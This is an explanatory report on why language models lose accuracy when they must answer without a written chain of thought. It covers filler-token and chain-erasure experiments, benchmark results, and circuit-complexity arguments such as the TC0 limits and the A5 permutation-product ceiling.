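# Training language models to reason in writing and in hidden states, and why accuracy falls without written steps

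## Written and hidden reasoning, and what it means to remove the steps

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a problem, the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, or it can answer directly, doing any working internally. The written steps are usually called a *chain of thought*, or chain for short, and most of the strongest current models produce one by default. Without it, their accuracy on hard problems drops, often steeply. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether different training would help.

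### Tokens, layers and passes

The model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one position after a given layer is a *hidden state*, and one run through the whole stack is a *forward pass*. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the next pass uses the longer text as input.

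A model can use an intermediate result in two ways. It can pass the result up through its layers within a single forward pass, or it can write the result as a token and read it back in at the first layer. The number of layers limits how many steps the first way allows. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) illustrates this with a three-layer model, where information can move at most three steps in one pass. Looking back at earlier positions doesn't raise the limit, because a hidden state can only read from the layer below. A longer input therefore adds computation within each layer but doesn't allow more steps in sequence. A written token goes through every layer again, so a chain of 200 tokens gives the model 200 passes in sequence.

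Written reasoning is limited by how little information each token can hold. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token holds about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers holds about 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures measure raw storage, not useful information, but the difference explains much of the interest in models that reason in hidden states instead of in writing.

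### One problem, five ways

A shop buys three boxes of 12 pens, returns 8 pens, and shares the rest equally among 4 people. How many does each person get? Three times 12 is 36, 36 minus 8 is 28, and 28 divided by 4 is 7. Each step after the first needs the result of the one before, so this is a small *serial* task.

**With a chain**, the model writes 36, then 28, then 7, with some words around them, so no single pass has to solve the whole problem. When the model has to produce 28, for example, 36 is already in the text, and it only needs to do one subtraction.

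When the model answers in one pass, it writes "7" directly after the question. If it computes 36 and 28 at all, they exist only as patterns in its hidden states, and 36 has to form in an earlier layer than 28. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found roughly this order in DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on similar chained sums (ab is 51, da is twice ab minus 21, what is three times da minus 79?). The early quantities appeared in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

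But a model can also reach a right answer by a shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes arithmetic experiments in which models treated the operations as if their order made no difference. This worked on problems that followed a fixed template but failed when the experimenters shuffled the premises. A model trained on many problems about boxes and returns might answer 7 without representing 28.

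**With filler tokens.** The experimenter inserts text between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The text is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any particular one, but it gives the model more positions to compute in. At each dot the model computes hidden states that can draw on the question, and the answer position can then draw on those states. In the chained sums, Brauer and colleagues found the same intermediate values spread across the dots, appearing in the same order through the layers as without filler. Filler therefore adds positions but no layers. Even so, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these sums from 31% to 61%. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same on common benchmarks with filler as without.

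**With latent steps.** The model runs a pass, but instead of turning the final hidden state into a token it feeds the state itself back in as the next input. Zhu and colleagues write the difference in two lines. An ordinary written step is

$$y_{t+1} = \text{Decode}(\text{Transform}(x_t, S_t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the current activation and $S_t$ is the stored context. A latent step drops the decoding:

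$$z_{t+1} = \text{Transform}(z_t, S_t).$$

In an idealized version of the pen problem, the first latent step holds 36, the second holds 28, and then the model returns to words and writes 7. An actual vector might instead hold a blend of several partial results, or something that doesn't correspond to any arithmetic quantity.

A **looped model** applies the same layers several times before it outputs a token. In an idealised picture, it computes 36 on the first pass through the stack, 28 on the second and 7 on the third. Looping adds depth without adding parameters or text. The technical report *Think Twice* (2026) describes Metis-1.6, a recent small model that sends each input through a single stack twice. Other designs include a stopping rule, so the number of passes can vary from token to token.

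### Explicit and implicit reasoning

Reasoning through a written chain is *explicit*. Multi-step reasoning in hidden states, with no written step, is *implicit*. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give both the same two-stage form. For a model $\pi_\theta$ and a question $x$, explicit reasoning first produces written steps and then an answer $a$ that depends on them:

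$$y_{1:T} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:T}).$$

Implicit reasoning puts a sequence of internal states in their place:

$$h_{1:L} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_{1:L}).$$

In the pen problem, the $y$'s are the lines containing 36 and 28, and the $h$'s are whatever the model holds in their place.

Li and colleagues sort the methods for implicit reasoning into three families. *Latent optimization* trains the internal representations themselves. Some of these methods mix special latent tokens in with ordinary text, some replace whole written steps with vectors, and some train a model's ordinary hidden states to do the reasoning that another model writes out. *Signal-guided control* inserts something that prompts extra internal computation, such as filler tokens or *pause tokens*, which are blank tokens that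 developers add to the vocabulary for this purpose. *Layer-recurrent execution* refers to looped models. The plain single pass, which most existing models use when they have to answer at once, falls outside all three families because it needs no special method.

The word "hidden" can be confusing here because companies often hide written reasoning from their users. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains that Claude works through a problem in its own words before answering, and that users see at most a summary. OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens that its interface doesn't show. Li and colleagues classify reasoning by whether the user can see the steps, which taken literally would make all of this implicit. That seems like the wrong criterion. These models turn their intermediate results into tokens and feed every token into the next pass, so the computation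 is that of explicit reasoning whether or not users can read it.

### Three things that "no reasoning" can mean

A results table with a column for "no reasoning" may report any of three quite different experiments.

In the first case, someone has switched off a model's thinking mode. Many current models are hybrids, which Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, describe as one set of weights with two modes, one that writes a chain of reasoning before the response and one that doesn't. The chain normally sits in a marked-off block before the answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) explains that Qwen3-8B's no-thinking template supplies a block that is already closed.

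The model can then still work through the problem in the answer itself, and it usually does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found that Qwen3-8B with thinking off still produced an average of 958 tokens per problem on one mathematics benchmark and about 4,060 on a harder one, compared with about 4,380 and 11,390 with thinking on. A judge model detected reasoning in the visible text of 92–100% of the thinking-off responses from three Qwen3 models. (They call this "implicit reasoning", which is close to the opposite of the sense above.) On the pen problem, such a model would quite likely write down 36 and 28 even with thinking off. An accuracy figure from this setting therefore measures the effect of a shorter chain.

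Even this test is unavailable on several of the newest models. Anthropic's interface rejects requests to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's interface rejects a reasoning effort of "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

In the second experiment, the model is told to give only the answer. The prompt in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a set of experiments on arithmetic and competition problems, includes the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Ten solved examples come first, each with only the answer. For Anthropic's models, the experimenter also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next. If a model thinks by default, its thinking must also be suppressed. Brauer and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.5 by supplying an empty thinking block, as in the hybrid models' no-thinking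 mode, but with only the answer to follow. This second experiment measures *no-chain accuracy* most cleanly, as long as someone checks that the replies contain no steps.

The third removes the chain after the model has written it. He and colleagues let open models finish thinking, replaced the contents of the thinking block with filler or with nothing, and made the models answer immediately. The replacement doesn't depend on what the chain contained, so none of the working survives, and the model has to answer from the question much as if it had never written anything.

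The model is still in a slightly odd position, at the end of a thinking block full of dots, which may be unlike anything in its training. He and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments of this kind had a related problem, since a drop in accuracy could come from the missing chain or from the way the model reads what remains. On the mathematics benchmarks, their four ways of erasing the chain gave accuracies within 0.11 of each other. That spread is small next to the losses they measured, but large enough that results from two studies with different fillers shouldn't be compared to the nearest percentage point.

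### How models learn to write steps, and the tests

Training happens in stages. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next token of general text. *Mid-training* continues this on a smaller, better selected mixture. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training on 10 trillion tokens, then filtering the same corpus more strictly and training on another trillion, a stage it calls "intensive pre-training". *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on examples of the desired behaviour, such as problems with full solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a reward scores them, often by checking only the final answer, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

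Written chains took over in the last two stages of training. According to Zhu and colleagues, chains began as a prompting trick, spread once fine-tuning exposed models to many worked solutions, and became the norm when reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, because models then developed chains that worked for them. Answers without steps make up a much smaller share of the training text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set that pairs the two modes but still contains about 13 tokens of thinking data for every token of non-thinking data. The model's developers had seen the longer thinking examples dominate training so much that a model would think even when told not to.

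Three mathematics benchmarks come up constantly in this research:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the pen problem would fit right in.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder problems, mostly from school competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for high-school students who did well in an earlier round, and with 30 problems a year, a single problem moves a score by 3.3 percentage points.

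Old problems make poor tests of implicit reasoning, because a model that remembers the answer needs no steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of older competition problems right with no chain of thought, including problems from past AIME papers, and that its success was unrelated to their difficulty. If the model were working the problems out, it should succeed less often on harder ones. The experiment therefore used a new set of more obscure problems, and on these the model did succeed less often as difficulty rose.

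### The rival views

He and colleagues argue that accuracy falls because some problems need more dependent steps than a fixed stack of layers can perform in a single pass, whatever the training. Another explanation, from research that Pan and colleagues review, is that training text often contains too few facts derived by combining other facts for a model to learn to combine facts without writing the steps. Some researchers are more hopeful about later training, and teach a model that already writes good chains to move the steps into its hidden states. Others think hidden reasoning must be part of pretraining. Brauer and colleagues cite a result that fits this view, in which pause tokens helped across benchmarks when introduced in pretraining but gave mixed results when introduced only in fine-tuning. Some also think one model should have both kinds of reasoning and switch between them, although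 Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, found that the no-thinking mode of current hybrid models behaves more like a softened form of thinking than like direct answering.

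## How much accuracy models lose without written steps

Open models lose most of their accuracy on competition mathematics without their chains. He et al. measured the loss in Qwen3-32B and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of small models that learned to reason from a larger model's chains. They changed each finished chain and then made the model answer immediately, as described in the previous section.

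### Erasing, cutting and shuffling finished chains

On MATH-500, replacing the chain of thought with filler of the same length lowered the four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME, to zero or nearly zero. He and colleagues treat the MATH-500 problems that were still answered correctly as ones a model can solve without serial work. The models probably also answered some from memory, because these problems have been public for years.

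Models still lost accuracy without written steps after reinforcement learning. A Qwen3-14B checkpoint trained with rewards for correct answers scored 87% on MATH-500 with its chain of thought and 32% with filler in its place. Accuracy also dropped steeply for checkpoints trained with random rewards.

All of these models learned to answer using a chain of written steps, so they can fail without one even on tasks that a single pass could in principle do. As a control, the same team had Qwen3-32B count marked items in a text. They expected filler to barely lower accuracy, but on the longest texts it fell from 97% to 17%. Erasing the chain therefore measures how much a particular model relies on it. Whether any training could remove that reliance is a separate question, which He and colleagues address with theorems rather than these benchmarks.

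Cutting a chain short gives a rough idea of when the answer arrives. With the first quarter of its chain, Qwen3-32B got 13% of the 2024 AIME right; with half it got 33%, and with three quarters 60%. The correct answer already appeared somewhere in the kept text in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. Accuracy stayed just below those figures at every cut, so the model was probably reading out answers that the chain had already reached and seldom finishing the work itself. (The check only looks for the answer as a string of characters, so a small number like 12 could turn up by accident.)

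Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the answer was still present in 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains. He et al. warn against reading too much into drops from token shuffling. They built two models that write identical chains and answer everything correctly, but shuffling the chains has no effect on one model's accuracy and makes the other's collapse. If accuracy survives a shuffle, the answer must be readable without the order, but a drop may come from how the model reads scrambled text.

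In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on larger models and included subjects other than mathematics. They used the 2025 AIME, CodeElo (competitive programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each). The table gives accuracy in percent with the full chain and with no chain, when the model had to answer at once.

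| Model | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78 → 0 | 56 → 8 | 58 → 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 → 4 | 50 → 22 | 71 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 89 → 0 | 63 → 0 | 79 → 47 |

The models' losses on the science questions are larger than they look, because guessing alone would score 25%. Measured from that baseline, the models lost roughly three fifths to two thirds of their accuracy. The code column is harder to interpret because a program is long, so a model can do some of its working while writing it. DeepSeek's zero is also suspicious, because the same model solved 18% of the problems when random tokens replaced the chain. Removing the chain probably disrupted the format of its replies.

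Shuffling the lines of a chain lowered these models' AIME scores by less than half a point. On code, it lowered OLMo's accuracy from 56% to 46% and GPT-OSS's from 50% to 43%, although the paper's summary extends the AIME finding to all three benchmarks. In mathematics, OLMo and DeepSeek answered about as well as before even with every word of the chain in random order, and GPT-OSS kept 62%. A version of OLMo with no fine-tuning tolerated this just as well, so models seem to learn during pretraining how to find an answer in a jumbled chain.

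Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the AIME chains from GPT-OSS. Masking all the letters raised accuracy from 91% to 96%. Masking all the digits lowered it to zero, but this hid the answer as well as the working, because AIME answers are whole numbers. A more informative test masked only the answer, and accuracy fell from 91% to 73%.

One of their examples suggests why accuracy didn't fall further. The problem asks for the sum of certain number bases, and the chain finds 21 and 49 and adds them to get 70. With every 70 masked, the chain still contains "21+49", so the model only has to do one addition. When the researchers also masked the letters and removed the question, accuracy dropped to 19%.

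### Models that keep reasoning when told to stop

The way an experimenter asks for the answer can affect accuracy as much as removing the chain of thought. With the chain removed but no restriction on the reply, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46% on the 2025 AIME. It scored 0% when its reply had to continue from "Thus, the answer is". OLMo fell from 28% to 0% in the same comparison. Both models had started reasoning again in their unrestricted replies.

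In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models still wrote out reasoning with thinking switched off. They used two yes/no benchmarks, two multiple-choice benchmarks and two open-ended ones, GSM8K and MATH. A judge model marked whether each response contained a visible step of inference, and five human annotators agreed with it 98.8% of the time on average. Such a step appeared in 99.7% of open-ended responses, 46% of multiple-choice responses and 5% of yes/no responses.

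The subject of the question also matters. On a multiple-choice test where every question had four options, Qwen3-32B wrote out some inference for 60% of the science and mathematics questions but only 4% of the humanities questions.

Scores with thinking off can therefore rise without any gain in implicit reasoning. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models cheaply, reported that models labeled "Instruct", meaning non-thinking, began to do much better on AIME and GPQA in late 2025. Written reasoning in their replies could explain the improvement.

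A firmer instruction to answer directly, without any reasoning, cut the share of open-ended responses with visible reasoning from 99.7% to 62%. It also lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15 points, averaged over the five models that allow thinking to be fully disabled. The loss without any reasoning must be larger, since most responses still contained some.

The harshest setting began the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Only four of the models allowed it. Their average accuracies, in percent, were:

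| Question type | Thinking off | Strict instruction | Reply begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

The 51-point drop in the bottom row is close to the loss from erasing chains on MATH-500, which was measured with a different method and mostly different models. Some of the drop comes from formatting problems. On yes/no questions, accuracy did not fall under the strict instruction but fell 9 points with the prepared opening, so the opening itself does some harm. Models sometimes left the box empty, put their working inside it, or gave a corrected answer afterwards that the scoring ignored. Removing the steps probably lowers accuracy on these open-ended questions by somewhere between the 12 points that these four models lost under the strict instruction and the 51 points here. I expect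 the loss to be nearer 51 points for the harder problems.

Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B numerical questions from two multiple-choice tests in three forms, with thinking off throughout. The model got 78% right when it could choose from options, 79% when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and 53% when it had to produce the answer itself. With options, a model can check its work against them and is more likely to guess correctly, so a small loss on a multiple-choice test doesn't imply a small loss on open-ended problems.

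A model may have written steps even when its reply shows only an answer. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet model, set to low effort, that gave short final answers to two problems from the 2026 AIME. The answers used 755 and 1,627 billed output tokens, far more than the visible replies contained, so the model had written steps that the user never saw. It had correctly answered the problems in the same two positions in the 2025 AIME with about 10 billed tokens each, which is too few for any written reasoning and suggests that it remembered the answers. Anyone measuring accuracy without written steps through a commercial interface therefore has to check the token count as well as the reply.

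### What filler and repetition recover

The obscure competition problems described in the previous section give a cleaner estimate for a strong commercial model. Most of the 907 problems are easy by competition standards, and many need little more than basic algebra. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91% of them with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 45% with none.

Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem statement several times had the same effect. Other filler worked about as well for this model, with a row of dots giving 50% and 300 words of placeholder Latin giving 51%. The prompt's description of the filler did not matter either, which is evidence against the idea that the extra text merely served as a hint to try harder. Weaker models generally gained more from repeated problem statements than from filler, and very long filler often lowered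 accuracy again.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested filler with 13 models on 1,000 generated problems per task and report accuracy gains of up to 13 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.5 counted to 100 as filler, its accuracy rose from 46% to 57% on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points on the arithmetic but only 1 on multiplication, where it already scored 96%.

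Among open models, by contrast, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and Llama 4 Maverick gained 6, but neither clearly improved on the arithmetic. Counting did not help Qwen3-235B on either task, although random numbers and the digits of pi helped it multiply.

The largest gain Baherwani and colleagues report is also the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 62% to 92% on the arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let an experimenter begin the reply with "Answer:", and they warn that selection effects may have distorted its scores. The same warning applies to GPT-5.5, which scored 99.8% on the arithmetic and 98.5% on the multiplication before any filler. If those figures are sound, problems of this size no longer show any loss in the strongest models, and harder problems are needed to measure it.

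Filler can also reduce accuracy. Lists of animals or fruits lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 91% to nearly zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs.

Removing the written chain lowers accuracy by 40 points or more, and filler and repetition usually recover 5 to 13 points. The 30-point gain on chained sums in the previous section is an exception, and it came from a narrow kind of generated problem. Baherwani and colleagues also describe their gains as small compared with those from a written chain on the same problems.

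### Tasks where the steps add little or do harm

On some tasks, models lose little accuracy without written steps. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on operations with letters, such as counting the characters in a string or deciding whether it is a palindrome. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with thinking on and off on the four easiest tasks. Its scores on most of them were close to perfect, so thinking could not raise them much.

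Qwen3.6-27B was less accurate at identifying palindromes with thinking on, but only when the prompt included solved examples. With four examples, it scored 95% with thinking off and 89% with it on. With no examples, it scored 92% with thinking off and 96% with it on. Nearly all the extra errors in the four-example test were real palindromes that the model rejected. It correctly identified 91% of them with thinking off and 77% with it on.

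The effect changes sign with the number of examples, so it probably has as much to do with the prompt as with reasoning. Larni and colleagues note that turning thinking on or off also changes the template and the length of the output. Their result is good evidence against leaving thinking on for every task, but weaker evidence that the steps themselves do harm.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of one driving model with the same design but different amounts of training. They scored each version's choice of direction by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and mistaken choices. Writing out reasoning steps before the decision raised the least trained version's score from 63.7 to 68.9, but lowered the middle version's from 70.4 to 69.1 and the most trained version's from 73.5 to 72.1.

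These losses are small but well above the reported variation of about 0.1. They are at least partly due to the quality of the chains, since more concise and better organised chains raised the most trained version's score to 73.9, slightly above its score with no chain.

The model used what it wrote, since F1 fell from 72.1 to 11.8 when the researchers replaced its chain with one that didn't fit the scene. A chain can therefore mislead a model that would have decided correctly from the camera image alone. Choosing a direction may also require few steps that depend on earlier ones, in which case a chain would help little.

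Lin and colleagues say the same pattern extends to robot arms, but in their results there, a chain raised the success rate from 62.0% to 67.1% rather than lowering it. A model trained to act first and explain afterwards reached 69.2%. Its explanation came too late to affect the action, so the researchers credit the gain over the model with no chain to training on the explanations.

### Published scores with thinking on and off

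Users can't turn off thinking in the strongest public models, so this comparison isn't possible for them. KMed-31B, a medical model from November 2026 built on Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, is among the newest models with published results both with and without thinking. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the thinking version scores 9.61 points higher than the non-thinking version on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that graders mark against written criteria. It scores 8.98 points higher on HealthBench Professional.

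In the original Gemma model, those gaps were only 0.85 and 4.05 points. Medical training raised the HealthBench Hard score by 27.68 points with thinking and 18.92 without. On multiple-choice medical tests, training helped the non-thinking version more, raising its scores by up to 2.49 points while the thinking version's scores barely changed.

KMed-31B's thinking and non-thinking modes are separately trained models, so these gaps include the effect of any difference in training as well as the effect of thinking. The non-thinking model can still reason in its answer.

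Testing a single model with thinking switched on and off avoids the first problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 53.2% with thinking on and 56.8% with it off on questions about three-dimensional scenes. The reported variation is 4.2 points with thinking on and 1.6 with it off, so the difference could easily be noise.

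## The view that a single pass is too shallow

If accuracy falls without written steps because a single pass has too few layers, changing the model's training data or rewards cannot help. Some problems need more steps as the input grows, but the number of layers stays fixed. This argument rests on theorems, so we can say fairly exactly what it covers.

### One pass as a circuit

Complexity theorists often describe a computation as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, however much hardware is available.

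A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can be converted into a circuit one layer at a time. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions and applies a small fixed function to the result. The average is the hard part to convert because it adds up as many numbers as there are tokens, but a circuit can compute it in a constant number of levels if it has *majority gates*, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Each layer therefore becomes a block of gates with a fixed depth. A longer input makes the blocks wider but doesn't increase the number of blocks.

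The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ consists of circuits with majority gates, constant depth and a size that grows polynomially with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass falls in this class if the model stores each number with about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. They also speculated that this limit comes from parallelism, and that any design as easy to run in parallel, and so to train at massive scale, should have a similar one.

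$\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains more than one might expect, including multiplication, division and sorting. It appears not to include tracking the state of a finite-state machine through a long input, or deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, but nobody has proved this. It is still unknown whether $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). Most theorists believe it doesn't, and the impossibility results in this field usually assume this.

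### What each written token adds

Each written token adds another pass, and so more depth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain from a chain of thought depends on its length. For an input of length $n$, a chain of about $\log n$ steps adds very little, and they could not identify a concrete problem where it would help. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

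The proof uses the chain as a record of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer with a tape and a moving head. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way the head moved, so the chain provides memory as well as extra depth. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

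There is no length beyond which more steps stop helping. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for chains at least as long as the input, and for any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with about $r(n)$ steps. Their proof builds on a classical theorem about Turing machines, so it doesn't need an unproved conjecture.

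### A product worked by hand

The standard test of serial computation is a product of permutations. Put five balls, A to E, in five numbered cups. Move *p* shifts the ball in cup 1 to cup 2, the one in cup 2 to cup 3, and the one in cup 3 to cup 1. Move *q* does the same with cups 3, 4 and 5. Starting from ABCDE, the sequence *p*, *q*, *p* gives:

- after *p*: CABDE
- after *q*: CAEBD
- after *p*: ECABD

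The sequence *p*, *p*, *q* uses the same moves but ends at BCEAD, so counting the moves isn't enough to find the answer. If the task were to add numbers modulo 60, the order wouldn't matter and a circuit could add them all at once.

Combinations of *p* and *q* can produce 60 arrangements, and the 60 rearrangements that produce them form a group called $A_5$. In the general task, the model receives $n$ elements of the group and must find their product. With a chain of thought, it can write the running product after each element, so each step requires only one multiplication.

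A faster way is to multiply neighbouring elements in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Eight elements take seven multiplications but only three rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly, like $\log n$, but a model with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. No other method can avoid this unless constant-depth circuits can do everything that circuits of depth $\log n$ can.

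### The ceiling of a task

The results above are about which problems some transformer could solve, given the right weights. He and colleagues ask what a particular trained model can do once its chain is gone. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\left[C(x,r) = y(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a random question of length $n$, $y(x)$ is its correct answer, and $r$ is a string of random bits. The circuit $C$ has depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$. Both $d$ and $s$ must stay fixed as $n$ grows, because otherwise a lookup table could answer every question of a given length, and every ceiling would be 1.

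A task is *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit gets every input right, *average-case serial* if the ceiling stays clearly below 1, and *maximally serial* if the ceiling is no better than guessing. Permutation products provide an example of each:

| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| $A_5$, when almost every input has at most three elements that move anything | Depends on the inputs | Close to 1 | Inherently serial |
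| $S_5$ (all 120 rearrangements), random inputs | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| $A_5$, random inputs | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

In $S_5$ a circuit can do better than chance because every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. The circuit can count the odd rearrangements to determine whether the product is even or odd, then pick at random from the 60 candidates that remain.

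$A_5$ has no such shortcut. If the usual conjecture holds, no shallow circuit can do even slightly better than guessing on random sequences. Any sequence can be made to look completely random by inserting a random element followed by its inverse between each pair of neighbours, adding a random element at each end, and regrouping. The inserted pairs cancel, and the elements at the ends are easy to undo, so the original product can be recovered. A shallow circuit with a slight advantage on random sequences could therefore run on many disguised copies of any hard sequence, and combining its answers would give the right product almost every time, which the conjecture rules out.

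He and colleagues prove three theorems about trained models. Under the *Necessity* theorem, replacing a chain with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on its content, keeps the model's accuracy at or below the ceiling, however the model was trained. This is because the answer then depends only on the question and the replacement. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement, and the pass that reads it is also a shallow circuit. Together they form a somewhat deeper circuit whose depth is still constant, so the ceiling applies to it.

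The *Depth* theorem covers attempts to imitate the chain. Suppose a shallow procedure writes chains that resemble the model's own, and let $\eta_n$ be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

$$\text{accuracy with the chain} - \mathrm{shallow}_n \le \eta_n.$$

For a model that solves $A_5$ perfectly, the distance must be at least about 59/60, so no method can compress the chain for such a task into a fixed number of tokens and keep the accuracy at every input length.

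*Locality* is about the last step. The model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, so all the serial work must already be done, and a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the chain.

### Small transformers on the group $A_5$

He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers from scratch on these products. Models that learned to write each running product reached an accuracy of 1.000 on $A_5$ at every length up to 128 elements. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the running products, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing (0.0167).

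Reinforcement learning didn't change this. The team first trained models briefly on written chains of 32 elements, then rewarded them only for correct final answers. These models scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

Other models had to answer in a single pass. To give them the best chance, the team trained them with the correct running product as a target at every position. The team then measured how far into a sequence each model could still compute the running product with at least 90% accuracy. This limit rose quickly with depth, from about 8 elements with two layers to about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The longest sequences in this comparison had 128 elements, so the last figure may be too low.

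In a related experiment, four-layer models wrote only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. Only models that wrote every product did better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input. But it is weak evidence about depth, because four layers can multiply 30 elements in one pass and should have no trouble with two. The models probably failed to learn the task. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, used different training methods and got 100% on products of 64 group elements with only 32 written steps.

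### How many reasoning tokens a task needs

A single pass can also be limited by how much information its positions can exchange. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit with a model called the *bounded attention prefix oracle*, or BAPO. BAPO cuts the text at an arbitrary point. Information from before the cut can reach the later part only through a summary of $a$ bits, computed without access to the later text, and at most $b$ individual tokens that the later part looks up. Both $a$ and $b$ stay constant as the input grows.

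Deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros requires the summary to hold a count, which takes more bits for longer strings. Deciding whether the number of ones is odd takes only one bit, so that task is easy in the BAPO model. The circuit argument doesn't separate the two tasks, because $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains both. A BAPO bound is therefore a separate reason to need a chain and doesn't show that a task needs depth.

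Tomlinson and colleagues proved that three tasks need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The tasks are the majority question about ones and zeros, checking whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last number to a multiple of a given number, and checking whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Because there are more possible beginnings than summaries, they can find two inputs that have different answers but look identical across the cut. They choose the inputs so that this also holds at every step of a short chain of reasoning, so the model writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong.

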